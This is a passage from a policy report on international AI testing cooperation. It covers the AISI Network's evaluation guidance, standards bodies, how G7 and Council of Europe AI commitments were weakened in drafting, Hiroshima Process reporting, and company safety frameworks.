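The exercises also did not address the hardest question about access, which is whether a developer would trust several governments at once to test an unreleased model. The Network has named three of the models it used (Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2), and all three were already public.

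### The first best-practice document

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus that members had found by February 2026. Most are general principles. Testers should state their objective, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and consider different languages. Members then turned some of this into detailed advice in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which they completed in time for a meeting in Seoul that July.

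The advice is for "third-party evaluators", outside organisations that test models, and especially for newcomers. A tester should first decide why the test is needed and define exactly what it will measure. The tester should then check that an existing benchmark measures this, is hard enough to separate good models from better ones, and hasn't leaked into the models' training data.

To keep results comparable, members agreed that testers should always score different models' answers in the same way. Testers may prompt the models differently if they want to find each one's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model can handicap another. This distinction between scoring and prompting deals with the pilot's SQuAD2.0 problem. Members also agreed that testers should record every change they make, and why.

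The Network's most concrete advice on elicitation addresses a common error: testers overstate a model's ability when they improve their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, using 70% to 80% to improve the prompts, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test.

Testers should also record the following:

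- the model version, and the company that ran it for them
- the temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed
- whether safeguards were on or off
- the number of trials, and how they combined the outcomes

They should keep full logs and compare a sample of any AI judge's verdicts with human verdicts. With such a record, a reader could see why Institutes A and B reported 38% and 66%.

The members did not set a standard number of attempts, a token budget or a capability threshold, and they explicitly left out the interpretation of results. A tester who followed all the advice and found that a model scored 70% on a hacking benchmark would have no guidance on whether that score was alarming.

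The document also does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Governments would need those tests for most of the dangers in the G7's October statement, including hacking, loss of control and help with biological attacks. Members have started with the easiest kind of test, which is reasonable for a first document, but the title "best practice" could lead a minister to think they have agreed on more.

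Several questions remain open even for automated tests. Members hadn't decided whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, or how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output doesn't mention this. In February they had also failed to agree on how flexible a report template should be. Singapore, Canada and France have since published papers on some of these questions, but each paper came from a single institute. According to AISI, the Network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

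### The formal standards route

Formal standards, which regulators can later require, take longer to write than the Network's advice. Three sets of bodies matter most here.

ISO and IEC, which write international standards, have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. An auditor can use it to check whether a developer has a procedure for assessing risks, but not whether a model can hack a bank. The committee has also been working on a series of standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with a planned part on red-teaming.

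In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, for standards to support the AI Act. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The standards mainly cover high-risk systems, and the delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for those systems. Developers of frontier models can rely on the Code of Practice until there is a European standard for such models.

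ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has been quicker on security. In April 2025 it published a specification, TS 104 223, based on a code of practice that the British government had issued three months earlier. The specification includes testing before release, but its purpose is to protect AI systems from attackers, not to assess whether the systems could themselves be used as weapons.

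None of these bodies seems to have finished a standard for testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities. An ISO standard typically takes about three years, so one started just after the Bletchley summit would be finishing about now, and work on it would have begun before any government institute had published a joint test. By comparison, models took only about eight months to get from AISI's 32-step range to its hardest one.

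Particular tasks, budgets and pass marks would therefore become outdated too quickly to include in a formal standard. Definitions, report fields and rules for keeping logs go out of date much more slowly, so a three-year process could suit them well. ETSI's example also suggests that a standards body can move faster when a government brings it a nearly finished text, so the Network's guidance could be a useful first draft.

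### Which parts are close to agreement

| Part of common criteria | How close the technicians are | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Not close | The Network's advice applies to any language model, with no line for frontier models |
| Which risks | Partly there | Members have tested fraud, leaks and hacking together, but have no agreed list |
| Which methods | Close for automated benchmarks, not for agents | Guidance on agents, safeguards and model behaviour |
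| Which thresholds | Not close | Any shared view of which results are dangerous |
| What to report, to whom | Close on what to record | A common template, and rules on what to withhold and who receives it |
| Who tests, with what access | Not close | Shared access to unreleased models, and more institutes that can run tests |

Governments could probably agree on reporting first. Members already agree on most of what a tester should write down, and an institute could adopt a common report form without changing its tests. The form would also be useful for reporting tests of AI agents, even before anyone agrees on the best way to test them.

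Thresholds are the hardest part to agree on, and the difficulty is only partly technical. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, and better methods could reduce the margin of error, but only governments can decide how much risk to accept. The tasks, the number of attempts and the rule for counting successes have to be settled first, because a 50% threshold means nothing without them.

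## Why are specific commitments so often weakened?

The best-supported explanation is that negotiators weaken commitments to win the signature of a government that prefers a weaker text and could do without an agreement. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, the case with the fullest set of public drafts, fits this explanation. In that treaty and in the G7's 2023 principles, governments softened several commitments but kept a clause on testing, probably because the clause never specified a test.

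### What counts as weakening

A vague statement is poor evidence that anyone weakened it, because the drafters may never have considered anything firmer. To show weakening, a reader needs an earlier draft or proposal to compare with the final text. That comparison shows what changed but not who asked for the change.

| Case | What there is to compare | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI treaty, 2022–2024 | Four drafts and the final treaty | Weaker on companies and on a common risk method; a testing duty added |
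| Hiroshima guiding principles, October 2023 | A consultation draft and the final text | Weaker on audits and training data; testing clause almost unchanged |
| Montréal declaration, December 2025 | A near-final draft and the final text | No change to the AI wording |
| Évian growth statement, June 2026 | Press quotations from a draft | One word changed in a phrase about finance |
| Kananaskis statement on AI, June 2025 | The final text only | Unknown |

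Only the first two cases are strong evidence that specific commitments were weakened. Nobody has published a stronger Kananaskis draft that the G7 leaders then cut down, although their priorities had clearly changed since 2023 and Tech Policy Press described the summit as part of a "broader retreat on governance".

Second-hand accounts of drafts can also mislead. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published the treaty's first draft on a page titled *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The page describes the draft as covering only the public sector, but Article 4 of the draft covers both public and private actors.

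### Three weeks in October 2023

The talks on the Hiroshima texts started slowly, then sped up. Table.Media's *International rules for AI* (2023) reports that in July 2023 Japan was still asking the other G7 members what framework they wanted, and that the White House had lost patience and was making its own push. G7 members agreed on a consultation draft of the guiding principles in Kyoto on 9 October, according to a Japanese government timeline. The European Commission opened a survey on the draft on 13 October, and the leaders issued the final version on 30 October.

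The table compares the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) with the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Advanced AI Systems* (2023).

| Subject | Consultation draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Advanced AI systems" | "The most advanced AI systems" |
| Training data | Developers "should commit" to safeguards, including on data that could give a model harmful capabilities | Developers "are encouraged" to manage data quality, to reduce harmful biases |
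| Audits | "Data input controls and audits" | "Data input measures"; no audits |
| States' human rights obligations | "To ensure that human rights are fully respected" | "To promote that human rights are fully respected" |
| Testing | Internal and independent external testing, such as red-teaming | The same |
| Information to share | Security risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards | The same, plus "evaluation reports" |

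The change to the training data principle matters most for dangerous capabilities. A developer that left detailed biological weapons data out of its training set would have been following the draft, but the final principle is about bias, personal data and intellectual property.

"To promote that human rights are fully respected" is odd English, which suggests that somebody replaced "ensure" with "promote" late in the drafting and didn't adjust the rest of the sentence. American officials had asked for the same replacement in the talks on urban warfare, so it is plausible that they made this edit too, but no public document shows who did.

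The final text is weaker overall, but not on evaluation. The drafters changed little on testing. They replaced "robustness" with "trustworthiness", which is harder to measure, but also added evaluation reports to the information that developers should share.

G7 governments had already agreed on the consultation draft by 9 October, so larger cuts may have come earlier. The members settled the accompanying code of conduct while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was in the United States to coordinate on AI, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). This suggests that American consent was important, but the article doesn't detail what anyone conceded.

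### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. From 2022 to 2024, its members and several other states negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than dangerous capabilities, but it is a useful comparison because all seven G7 states and the EU took part in the negotiations.

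The negotiators argued most about private companies. Under the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the committee's chair proposed, states would have applied the treaty "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept those words. By July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had dropped them, though its scope was still wide enough to include companies.

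In December the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three alternative versions of its scope. The first made no distinction between public and private actors. In the second, states had full duties only for public authorities and those acting on their behalf, and would take "appropriate steps" on private entities. The third covered both but let states deal with risks from private actors "progressively".

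The treaty talks deadlocked in January 2024, two months before the deadline, over whether to cover private companies. The United States and several allies threatened not to sign a treaty that did, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

The Council of Europe (2024) opened a treaty for signature that September. Its full duties cover public authorities and companies working for them. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so either by applying the treaty's rules or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state declares its choice when it joins and can change it at any time.

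*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws partly on interviews with people involved, calls this an opt-in approach and a sign of American influence. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. Still, every state must address the risks companies create and report on how it does so within two years, so companies are not entirely exempt.

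The negotiators also dropped a proposal much closer to common evaluation criteria. Under the June 2022 draft, states would have adopted a method for assessing AI risks, based on a shared model in an appendix and with "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying risky systems. The appendix contained only a title and the words "Under development", and the January 2023 draft had no appendix.

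Serious negotiations began only that spring, according to Hoxtell, so the drafters had removed the shared method before the main dispute over companies. They may have done so because delegations had objected in written comments, or because they had no finished method to include. The Council of Europe published a separate method, HUDERIA, in November 2024, but states don't have to use it.

Other clauses were weakened later. The July 2023 draft would have required states to ensure that adequate safety and security requirements were in place. Under the final treaty, they take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, which "could include" requirements on quality and security. A duty to create mechanisms for banning certain uses of AI became a duty to "assess the need" for a ban.

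By contrast, negotiators added a duty to test systems before use. The June 2022 draft had none, the July 2023 draft included one, and the final version also covers systems that developers have significantly modified. But states must require such testing only "where appropriate", and the treaty doesn't specify a method, a threshold or who does the testing. A government could accept this duty without knowing how demanding it would be, which is probably why it stayed in the treaty.

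### A small model of consensus

A simple model with invented numbers shows how one reluctant party can limit everyone else. Suppose three governments are negotiating a text on testing, with strictness ranging from 0 (no text) to 10. Their preferred levels are 8, 5 and 2, and each likes a text less the further it is from its preferred level, in either direction. Each accepts only a text it likes at least as much as no text.

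For the government at 2, no text and a text at 4 are both two points from its ideal, so it will accept a text at 4 but nothing higher. In general, a government accepts any text up to twice its ideal point.

| Ideal point | Distance from no text | Strictest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 10 (the top of the scale) |
| 5 | 5 | 10 (the top of the scale) |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Under consensus, all three governments have to accept the text, so it can be no higher than 4, even though two of them would like 5 or above. The result can be lower if the government at 2 writes the draft, because it can propose 2 and the others will accept that over nothing. If either of the others writes the draft, the best it can get is 4.

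If a model causes a serious incident and the reluctant government moves from 2 to 5, it will then accept anything up to 10, which becomes the new ceiling. Nobody wants a text that strict, but the government at 8 can now propose 8 and get it. A three-point move by one government has therefore doubled the strictest text that anyone would propose, from 4 to 8.

The G7's return to the subject of dangerous capabilities in May 2026, shortly after Anthropic restricted Mythos, somewhat resembles this. But ministers promised only to start discussions, so either no reluctant member had changed its position much or something else was keeping the commitment weak.

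The model leaves out side deals, which can get a government to accept more than it would otherwise. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes such a deal at the G7's 1978 summit in Bonn. West Germany promised extra economic stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised to try for 7% growth. Each government made its commitment partly in return for the others. Consensus can therefore produce precise commitments, at least when members have something to trade.

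It also leaves out vagueness. A phrase like "where appropriate" has no single position on the scale, because a strict government can read it as a 6 and a reluctant one as a 1. At Évian, the leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Each leader could have had a different standard in mind. The lawyers Schildkraut and Millar made a similar complaint about the Hiroshima code in *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024).

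Reputation also affects what a government will sign. A government may sign a stricter text than it wants because refusing alone would be embarrassing. It may also refuse a text it finds acceptable in order to look tough at home.

### Who can afford to refuse?

The treaty talks show that a government can get its way without a formal veto. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote at the Council of Europe, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. They could only refuse to sign, but their refusal would have made the treaty much less important. Hoxtell found that many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about attracting signatories than about an ambitious text. A joint G7 text needs the agreement of all seven members, so a threat to refuse should be at least as powerful there.

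Although the Americans resisted other commitments, they wanted the treaty to cover uses of AI for national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and the Americans gave way. On both companies and national security, the side that wanted the weaker commitment prevailed, as the model predicts.

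The AI Act is a good counterexample. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that in November 2023 the three countries wanted codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions, instead of firm legal obligations. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* pointed out that they could form a blocking minority. Yet the final Act has binding duties for the most capable models, backed by fines. The three governments presumably preferred that law to no law, so their power to block it gave them less leverage than it seemed to.

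The model also doesn't explain why a government would want a weaker commitment. One reason may be that it hosts the developers. The EU was already going to regulate companies through the AI Act, so a strict treaty would have required little more of it, while the United States would have needed new rules for its own companies. In the G7, the United States would also have to supply most of any shared test results. Bitter stresses that the other members depend on American models, so they would gain most from those results.

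Hosting frontier developers can't be the whole reason, because Canada, Japan, the UK and Israel host far fewer than the United States and still backed its position on companies. They may have wanted light rules themselves, or they may have cared more about having the United States in the treaty than about covering companies.

### Domestic law and company pressure

Domestic law explains the American position on the treaty better than general hostility to regulation does. The Biden administration wanted a binding treaty, but Congress was still debating AI, and officials could use only their existing powers, which covered federal agencies and their contractors but not companies in general. Hoxtell's interviewees said this was why the negotiators insisted on the narrower scope.

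Putnam's theory describes this situation well. A negotiator plays two games at once, one with other governments and one with the people at home who have to approve the deal. The deals those people would approve make up the negotiator's "win-set". A small win-set makes the talks more likely to fail, but it helps in bargaining because the negotiator can truthfully say that nothing stricter would pass at home.

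Differences in law can also make a text vaguer, even when nobody bargains hard. PACE understood that the drafters had to accommodate diverse legal traditions, but thought this had led to "very general and abstract provisions".

Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared G7 members' AI rules with the Hiroshima code and found them highly compatible, so domestic law need not prevent agreement. But the code doesn't say how to test models, so almost any national approach is compatible with it, which makes the finding less encouraging.

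In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, the Council of Europe's treaty was shallow for the EU, whose officials knew that following the AI Act would satisfy the treaty.

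Companies try to weaken specific duties. The clearest case is the American executive order of June 2026, which gave the government 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft. The cut is consistent with industry pressure, though the president also had his own worries about competition.

There is little evidence that companies influenced the two international texts. In the treaty talks, company representatives gave little input, and fewer of them attended after the July 2023 draft. They may have said little because the American government was already asking for what they wanted. At Évian, the heads of leading AI companies asked governments to do more, but no binding commitments followed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition on AI rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international testing forum (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic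 and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

### Unready tests, secrets and deadlines

Some commitments are weak because nobody knew how to write stronger ones. The empty appendix in the 2022 treaty draft is the best example. Even in late 2024, government testers got quite different scores from the same model on the same test, so a common pass mark set in 2023 would have meant little.

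The excuse that the science isn't ready has become less convincing, and it never applied to every commitment. Ministers don't need better science to set a date, promise to test before release, or decide who receives the results. By July 2026 the Network had agreed on most of what a tester should record. The G7 chair's statement of 20 October 2026 listed the Network as a useful body but didn't ask any government to use its advice.

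Secrecy is a stronger reason for vague thresholds. G7 members can't publish a shared threshold for models' hacking ability while the United States keeps its own threshold classified. They could still agree on reporting, as AISI's published results show. In October 2023, the G7 added evaluation reports to its list of information to share.

Secrecy also makes it harder to trace how commitments were weakened. The Council of Europe moved its drafting into a closed group of states after the United States requested it. The request was meant "to avoid countries' positions becoming public", according to a Euractiv report that Statewatch quoted. Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group was faster and let governments speak more candidly. Both accounts are plausible. A government may well find it easier to compromise in private, but it can also weaken a clause there without having to defend the change.

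The 2023 principles are the clearest example of deadlines weakening commitments. Yutaka Matsuo, a Japanese AI researcher, praised the seven months it took to produce the Hiroshima framework, saying "speed is of the essence", according to the Japanese government's account. The G7 left 17 days between the start of the EU's survey and the final text, which was very little time to resolve a dispute over audits other than by deleting the word. At the Council of Europe, the stalemate of January 2024 also ended in a compromise by March.

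Yet the treaty's negotiators had about two years, and the text still got weaker. The Commission slowed the talks in 2022 while it waited for its mandate. More time would probably have improved the drafting of the Hiroshima principles, but there is little reason to think it would have changed what the most reluctant government was willing to sign.

Immature science and secrecy can explain why the statements lack methods and thresholds. The more convincing explanation for the lack of dates and reporting duties is that at least one government didn't want them and could refuse without serious consequences.

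### Is a vague text worth having?

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the classic defence of soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They judged how "hard" an agreement is by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how far governments let a third party interpret or enforce it. Governments that soften any of these can agree faster, give up less sovereignty, and learn about a problem before they commit themselves.

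Less specific commitments suit AI well, because a precise test can be out of date within months. Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* reports that Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, argued in May 2023 that voluntary codes could fill the gap between a new technology's arrival and the laws governing it. Verdict reported that Vera Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called the Hiroshima code a bridge until regulation was in place.

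Vague wording also keeps governments involved, and they can tighten it later. They have done this once with the Hiroshima code. In March 2024, less than five months after the leaders issued the code, G7 ministers asked the OECD to develop tools to monitor it, according to CAIDP.

In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the Council of Europe's treaty is binding but imprecise, while the Network's advice is fairly precise but not binding. Precision is more useful for comparing test results, because two institutes can compare their scores if they voluntarily use the same number of attempts, but not if they are only legally obliged to test "where appropriate".

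The main reply is that governments may never tighten the text. The OECD gave the Hiroshima code some outside monitoring, but three years later the code's description of a good test was no more precise. Governments can also present compliance with a vague text as an achievement, though Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument suggests that such compliance shows very little.

A weak first text can make a stronger one harder to get. Suppose the three governments in the model have already agreed on a text at 2, which stays in force if new talks fail. The government at 2 has exactly what it wants and will reject any change, so the ceiling falls to 2, from 4 when the alternative was no text. The first text delays progress but doesn't rule it out, because if an incident later moves that government to 5, it will accept anything up to 8.

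In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested that a few governments that want deep cooperation could instead start by themselves and admit others later on the terms they have set. With frontier models, though, a small group without the United States would lack guaranteed access to most of the models it wanted to test.

An easier remedy under this model is to give a vague text an expiry date. If the text at 2 lapsed unless everyone renewed it, the reluctant government would again be choosing between a new text and nothing, so it would accept anything up to 4. In 2023 the G7 leaders promised no more than to update the Hiroshima texts when necessary, so a member that likes them as they are can wait.

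## What happens after a statement is issued?

Nobody enforces a G7 statement, so what happens next depends mostly on who volunteers to report and whether anyone checks. More organisations now report under the Hiroshima code, but readers can't use their answers to compare how well they test. G7 governments are rated highly for keeping their AI commitments, but few of those commitments have concerned testing. The commitments companies made at Seoul probably led some developers to publish safety frameworks sooner, but the law now influences the content of those frameworks more.

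### What the Hiroshima questionnaire covers

The OECD tried out its questionnaire on the code of conduct in summer 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to CAIDP. The version that opened in February 2025 had 39 questions, most of them open-ended.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, required developers to "describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" on models still in development. Other questions covered risk metrics, outside experts and secure test environments. Answers could be anywhere from one sentence to several pages long.

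Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't verify the answers. They can remove an organisation from the list of participants if its actions turn out not to match what it reported, but they would probably learn of this only from a journalist or a whistleblower.

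The OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, partly to make reporting easier for small firms. The new form replaces much of the free text with checkboxes.

| Subject | Version 1, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Describe them | Tick boxes for red-teaming, benchmarks, elicitation and others |
| Thresholds | Describe how the organisation classifies "unreasonable" risks | Describe how it sets thresholds for severe risks, with the Seoul commitments as an example |
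| Outside testers | Say whether and how it uses independent experts | Tick a box for third-party red-teaming, and say whether institutes from the Network are involved |
| Release decisions | Describe how testing informs action | Say who decides, on what evidence and with what safeguards |
| Security during tests | Say when tests take place in secure environments | Tick boxes such as network isolation and limits on internet access |
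| AI agents | No separate question | Tick boxes for controls such as human approval and logs of what the agent did |

The threshold question is probably the biggest improvement, because it lets the G7 follow up on a promise companies made elsewhere. But a company can still complete the testing questions without reporting the number of attempts, the token budget or any scores. Two developers might both tick "independent third-party red teaming" even if one hired a consultant for a week and the other gave AISI access to an unreleased model for months.

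### Who answered, and who didn't

The OECD published the first answers in April 2025, when 19 organisations had reported. The first round eventually produced 25 reports. For the new round, the OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November.

Nine of the 31 participants came from France, which had none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the new form in Paris, so a host government can apparently recruit participants at home. Japan had seven in both April 2025 and October 2026, as 春夏冬 noted.

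Only about five of the 31 organizations build leading general-purpose models, so the total is a poor measure of how much the public learns about frontier models. The others include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a South Korean preparatory school.

| Developer | First round | New round, by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Apparently reported |
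| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged to report, but hasn't |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged to report, but hasn't |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

By late May, more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral, had pledged to fill in the new form, according to the OECD (2026). Meta and xAI had not, and neither signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice, so the voluntary schemes tend to miss the same companies.

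The list doesn't include any Chinese developers either. Organisations can take part only if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule probably excludes most Chinese firms.

### Two answers to one question

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in April 2025, and their answers to the main testing question were very different.

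According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside red-teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, had access to successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before its launch. OpenAI also named the American and British institutes and two independent labs, METR and Apollo, as testers of its models, and said it reported on their findings "where possible and relevant".

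Anthropic (2025) answered the same question in one sentence referring readers to a section of its website. It gave similar references for most of the other questions about risk.

The two answers don't show which company tested more thoroughly. Anthropic's answer shows only that it kept the details somewhere else. OpenAI's answer has more numbers, but they describe the testers, not what the testers found. A hundred people could each have spent an afternoon or a month on the model. Neither answer would help a government decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

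Both companies said yes when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. This answer is the easiest to compare but one of the least informative, and version 2.0 has many more yes-or-no questions.

These two reports are fairly typical. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people and interviews with others. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third of them relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten mixed the two. Companies rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most didn't clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

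Bogen and colleagues also noticed that developers under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, although they had the staff to give more. These companies already publish long documents about their models and can refer to them instead. This saves work, but a company can later change its web page, and then readers can't tell what it had reported in a given year.

The OECD (2025) was more positive in its own analysis of 20 reports, finding that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to examine models. It rated larger technology firms' practices as more advanced, but it relied on the companies' own descriptions, so the ratings may partly reflect larger firms' ability to pay for better writers. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed some of the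 wide variation in the answers to the unstructured form.

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations, and some objected to the researchers' idea of ranking or scoring the reports. These objections matter because reporting is voluntary, so a company that expects a low score can stop. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding some quantitative measures and stating which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. An auditor's statement would probably help more than additional tick boxes.

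### Grading governments

The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, grades governments instead of companies. It selects some commitments from each summit and checks how far each member complied with them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply. The group then converts the average to a percentage, so +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

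By this measure, the G7 did very well after Kananaskis. Kirton reports that members' average compliance with the summit's digital, AI and quantum commitments was 91%, and that U.S. compliance was 84%. Over the longer run, members have complied with 74% of such commitments and the United States with 76%.

The conversion to percentages makes these scores look a bit better than the underlying grades. An average of 91% corresponds to +0.82. If no member got a −1, about 82% of the grades were for full compliance and 18% for partial compliance. On the same assumption, the United States fully complied about two-thirds of the time. A government that only partly complied with each commitment would score 50%.

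The usual objection is that vague promises are easy to keep. Kirton gives the averages without listing the commitments behind them, but two promises in the Kananaskis leaders' statement on AI show how far that is true.

The leaders told ministers to "explore strategic investments" that would speed up the use of AI in the public sector. A ministry could do this by commissioning a study and investing nothing, and would fail only if it ignored the subject completely.

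The leaders also promised that they "will leverage our existing government AI expertise" to set up the G7 AI Network. This promise is somewhat harder to keep, because an outsider can check whether the network exists and which governments take part. But a grader would still have to decide how much expertise is enough, since even a government that lends one official for a few days a year has leveraged some.

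So the objection is mostly right about the first promise and partly right about the second. The scores still have some meaning, because the United States scored below the average even though the commitments were mostly undemanding. Making promises more precise wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because a government may keep a precise promise by doing what it had already planned, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about treaties.

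The Kananaskis leaders didn't promise to test any models, so G7 members could have scored 100% without testing any.

### Why the Évian scores measure something else

The same group published another set of scores after the Évian summit in June 2026, which are easy to confuse with compliance scores. Two days before the summit, researchers listed goals that the leaders would have to meet for it to succeed. They took these goals from France's agenda, earlier summits, national speeches and similar sources (Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt, 2026, *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set*). The day after the summit, they graded how well the leaders' texts matched each goal.

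*2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scores how well the leaders' texts matched members' goals. The average was 75% for the 42 goals assigned to particular members and 59% for the American ones. The 59% means that the texts were a fairly poor match for what the researchers thought Washington wanted, not that the United States broke its promises. A separate list of 83 goals, sorted by subject, averaged 64%.

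The grading scale also makes the summit's results look better than they were. An F is worth 45% and an A+ is worth 90%, so leaders who ignored every goal would still get 45%. Foreign interference got that score because all seven of its goals failed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overall score of 75% would be about 67%, and the American score of 59% would be about 31%.

One goal was for leaders to commit to "strengthening international cooperation on AI risk assessment, evaluation, and mitigation frameworks". It got a B, worth 75%, for two passages, the leaders' request for finance ministers to discuss AI further and a line encouraging dialogue between cyber security agencies. Neither mentions evaluation, so the grade seems generous. The request to finance ministers also earned a C− as a match for a goal on retraining workers.

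At Évian, the leaders set a specific target for rare earths and permanent magnets, aiming to reduce their dependence on any single outside supplier to "under 60 per cent by 2030". Researchers will be able to check in 2030 whether the leaders met that target, but they will have no way to show that finance ministers discussed AI too little.

### What companies did after Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the French summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also found at least twelve and noted that the number had more than doubled that year. Sixteen companies signed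 the commitments originally and others joined later, so more than four frameworks were still missing.

A company can publish a framework and still leave the main promise unmet. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, has outside experts review the leading developers. In its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices. Companies still failed to meet basic requirements, including measurable thresholds and independent oversight. Companies were supposed to use thresholds to decide when to stop, which is impossible if the thresholds can't be measured.

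By the following summer, Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta had published more detail on how it identifies risks. But in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute still urged Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable and to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". The latter concerns the strongest part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop when a model's risks are too high.

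The record on outside testing is better, though the companies keep a lot of control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed a third independent lab, Pattern Labs, in addition to the testers it had named in its Hiroshima report. According to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind paid outside testers and let them choose their own methods, but its own staff then rated how harmful the results were and wrote the reports.

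That arrangement may be good enough for finding flaws, because outsiders can try things employees wouldn't think of. But it is a weak check on whether a model has crossed a threshold, since the company that wants to release the model also judges how serious the findings are.

### From promise to law

Parts of the Seoul commitments are now legal duties. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as does New York from January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice covers more of the Seoul text, including the commitment not to release models with unacceptable risk. All three jurisdictions still let each company choose its own thresholds, which is the main weakness of the Seoul commitments.

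Companies have rewritten their documents to fit the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU's legal term "systemic risk" and has risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four subjects in the EU's Code. METR (2025) published a free template for such documents, with headings for qualified evaluation teams and independent assessors.

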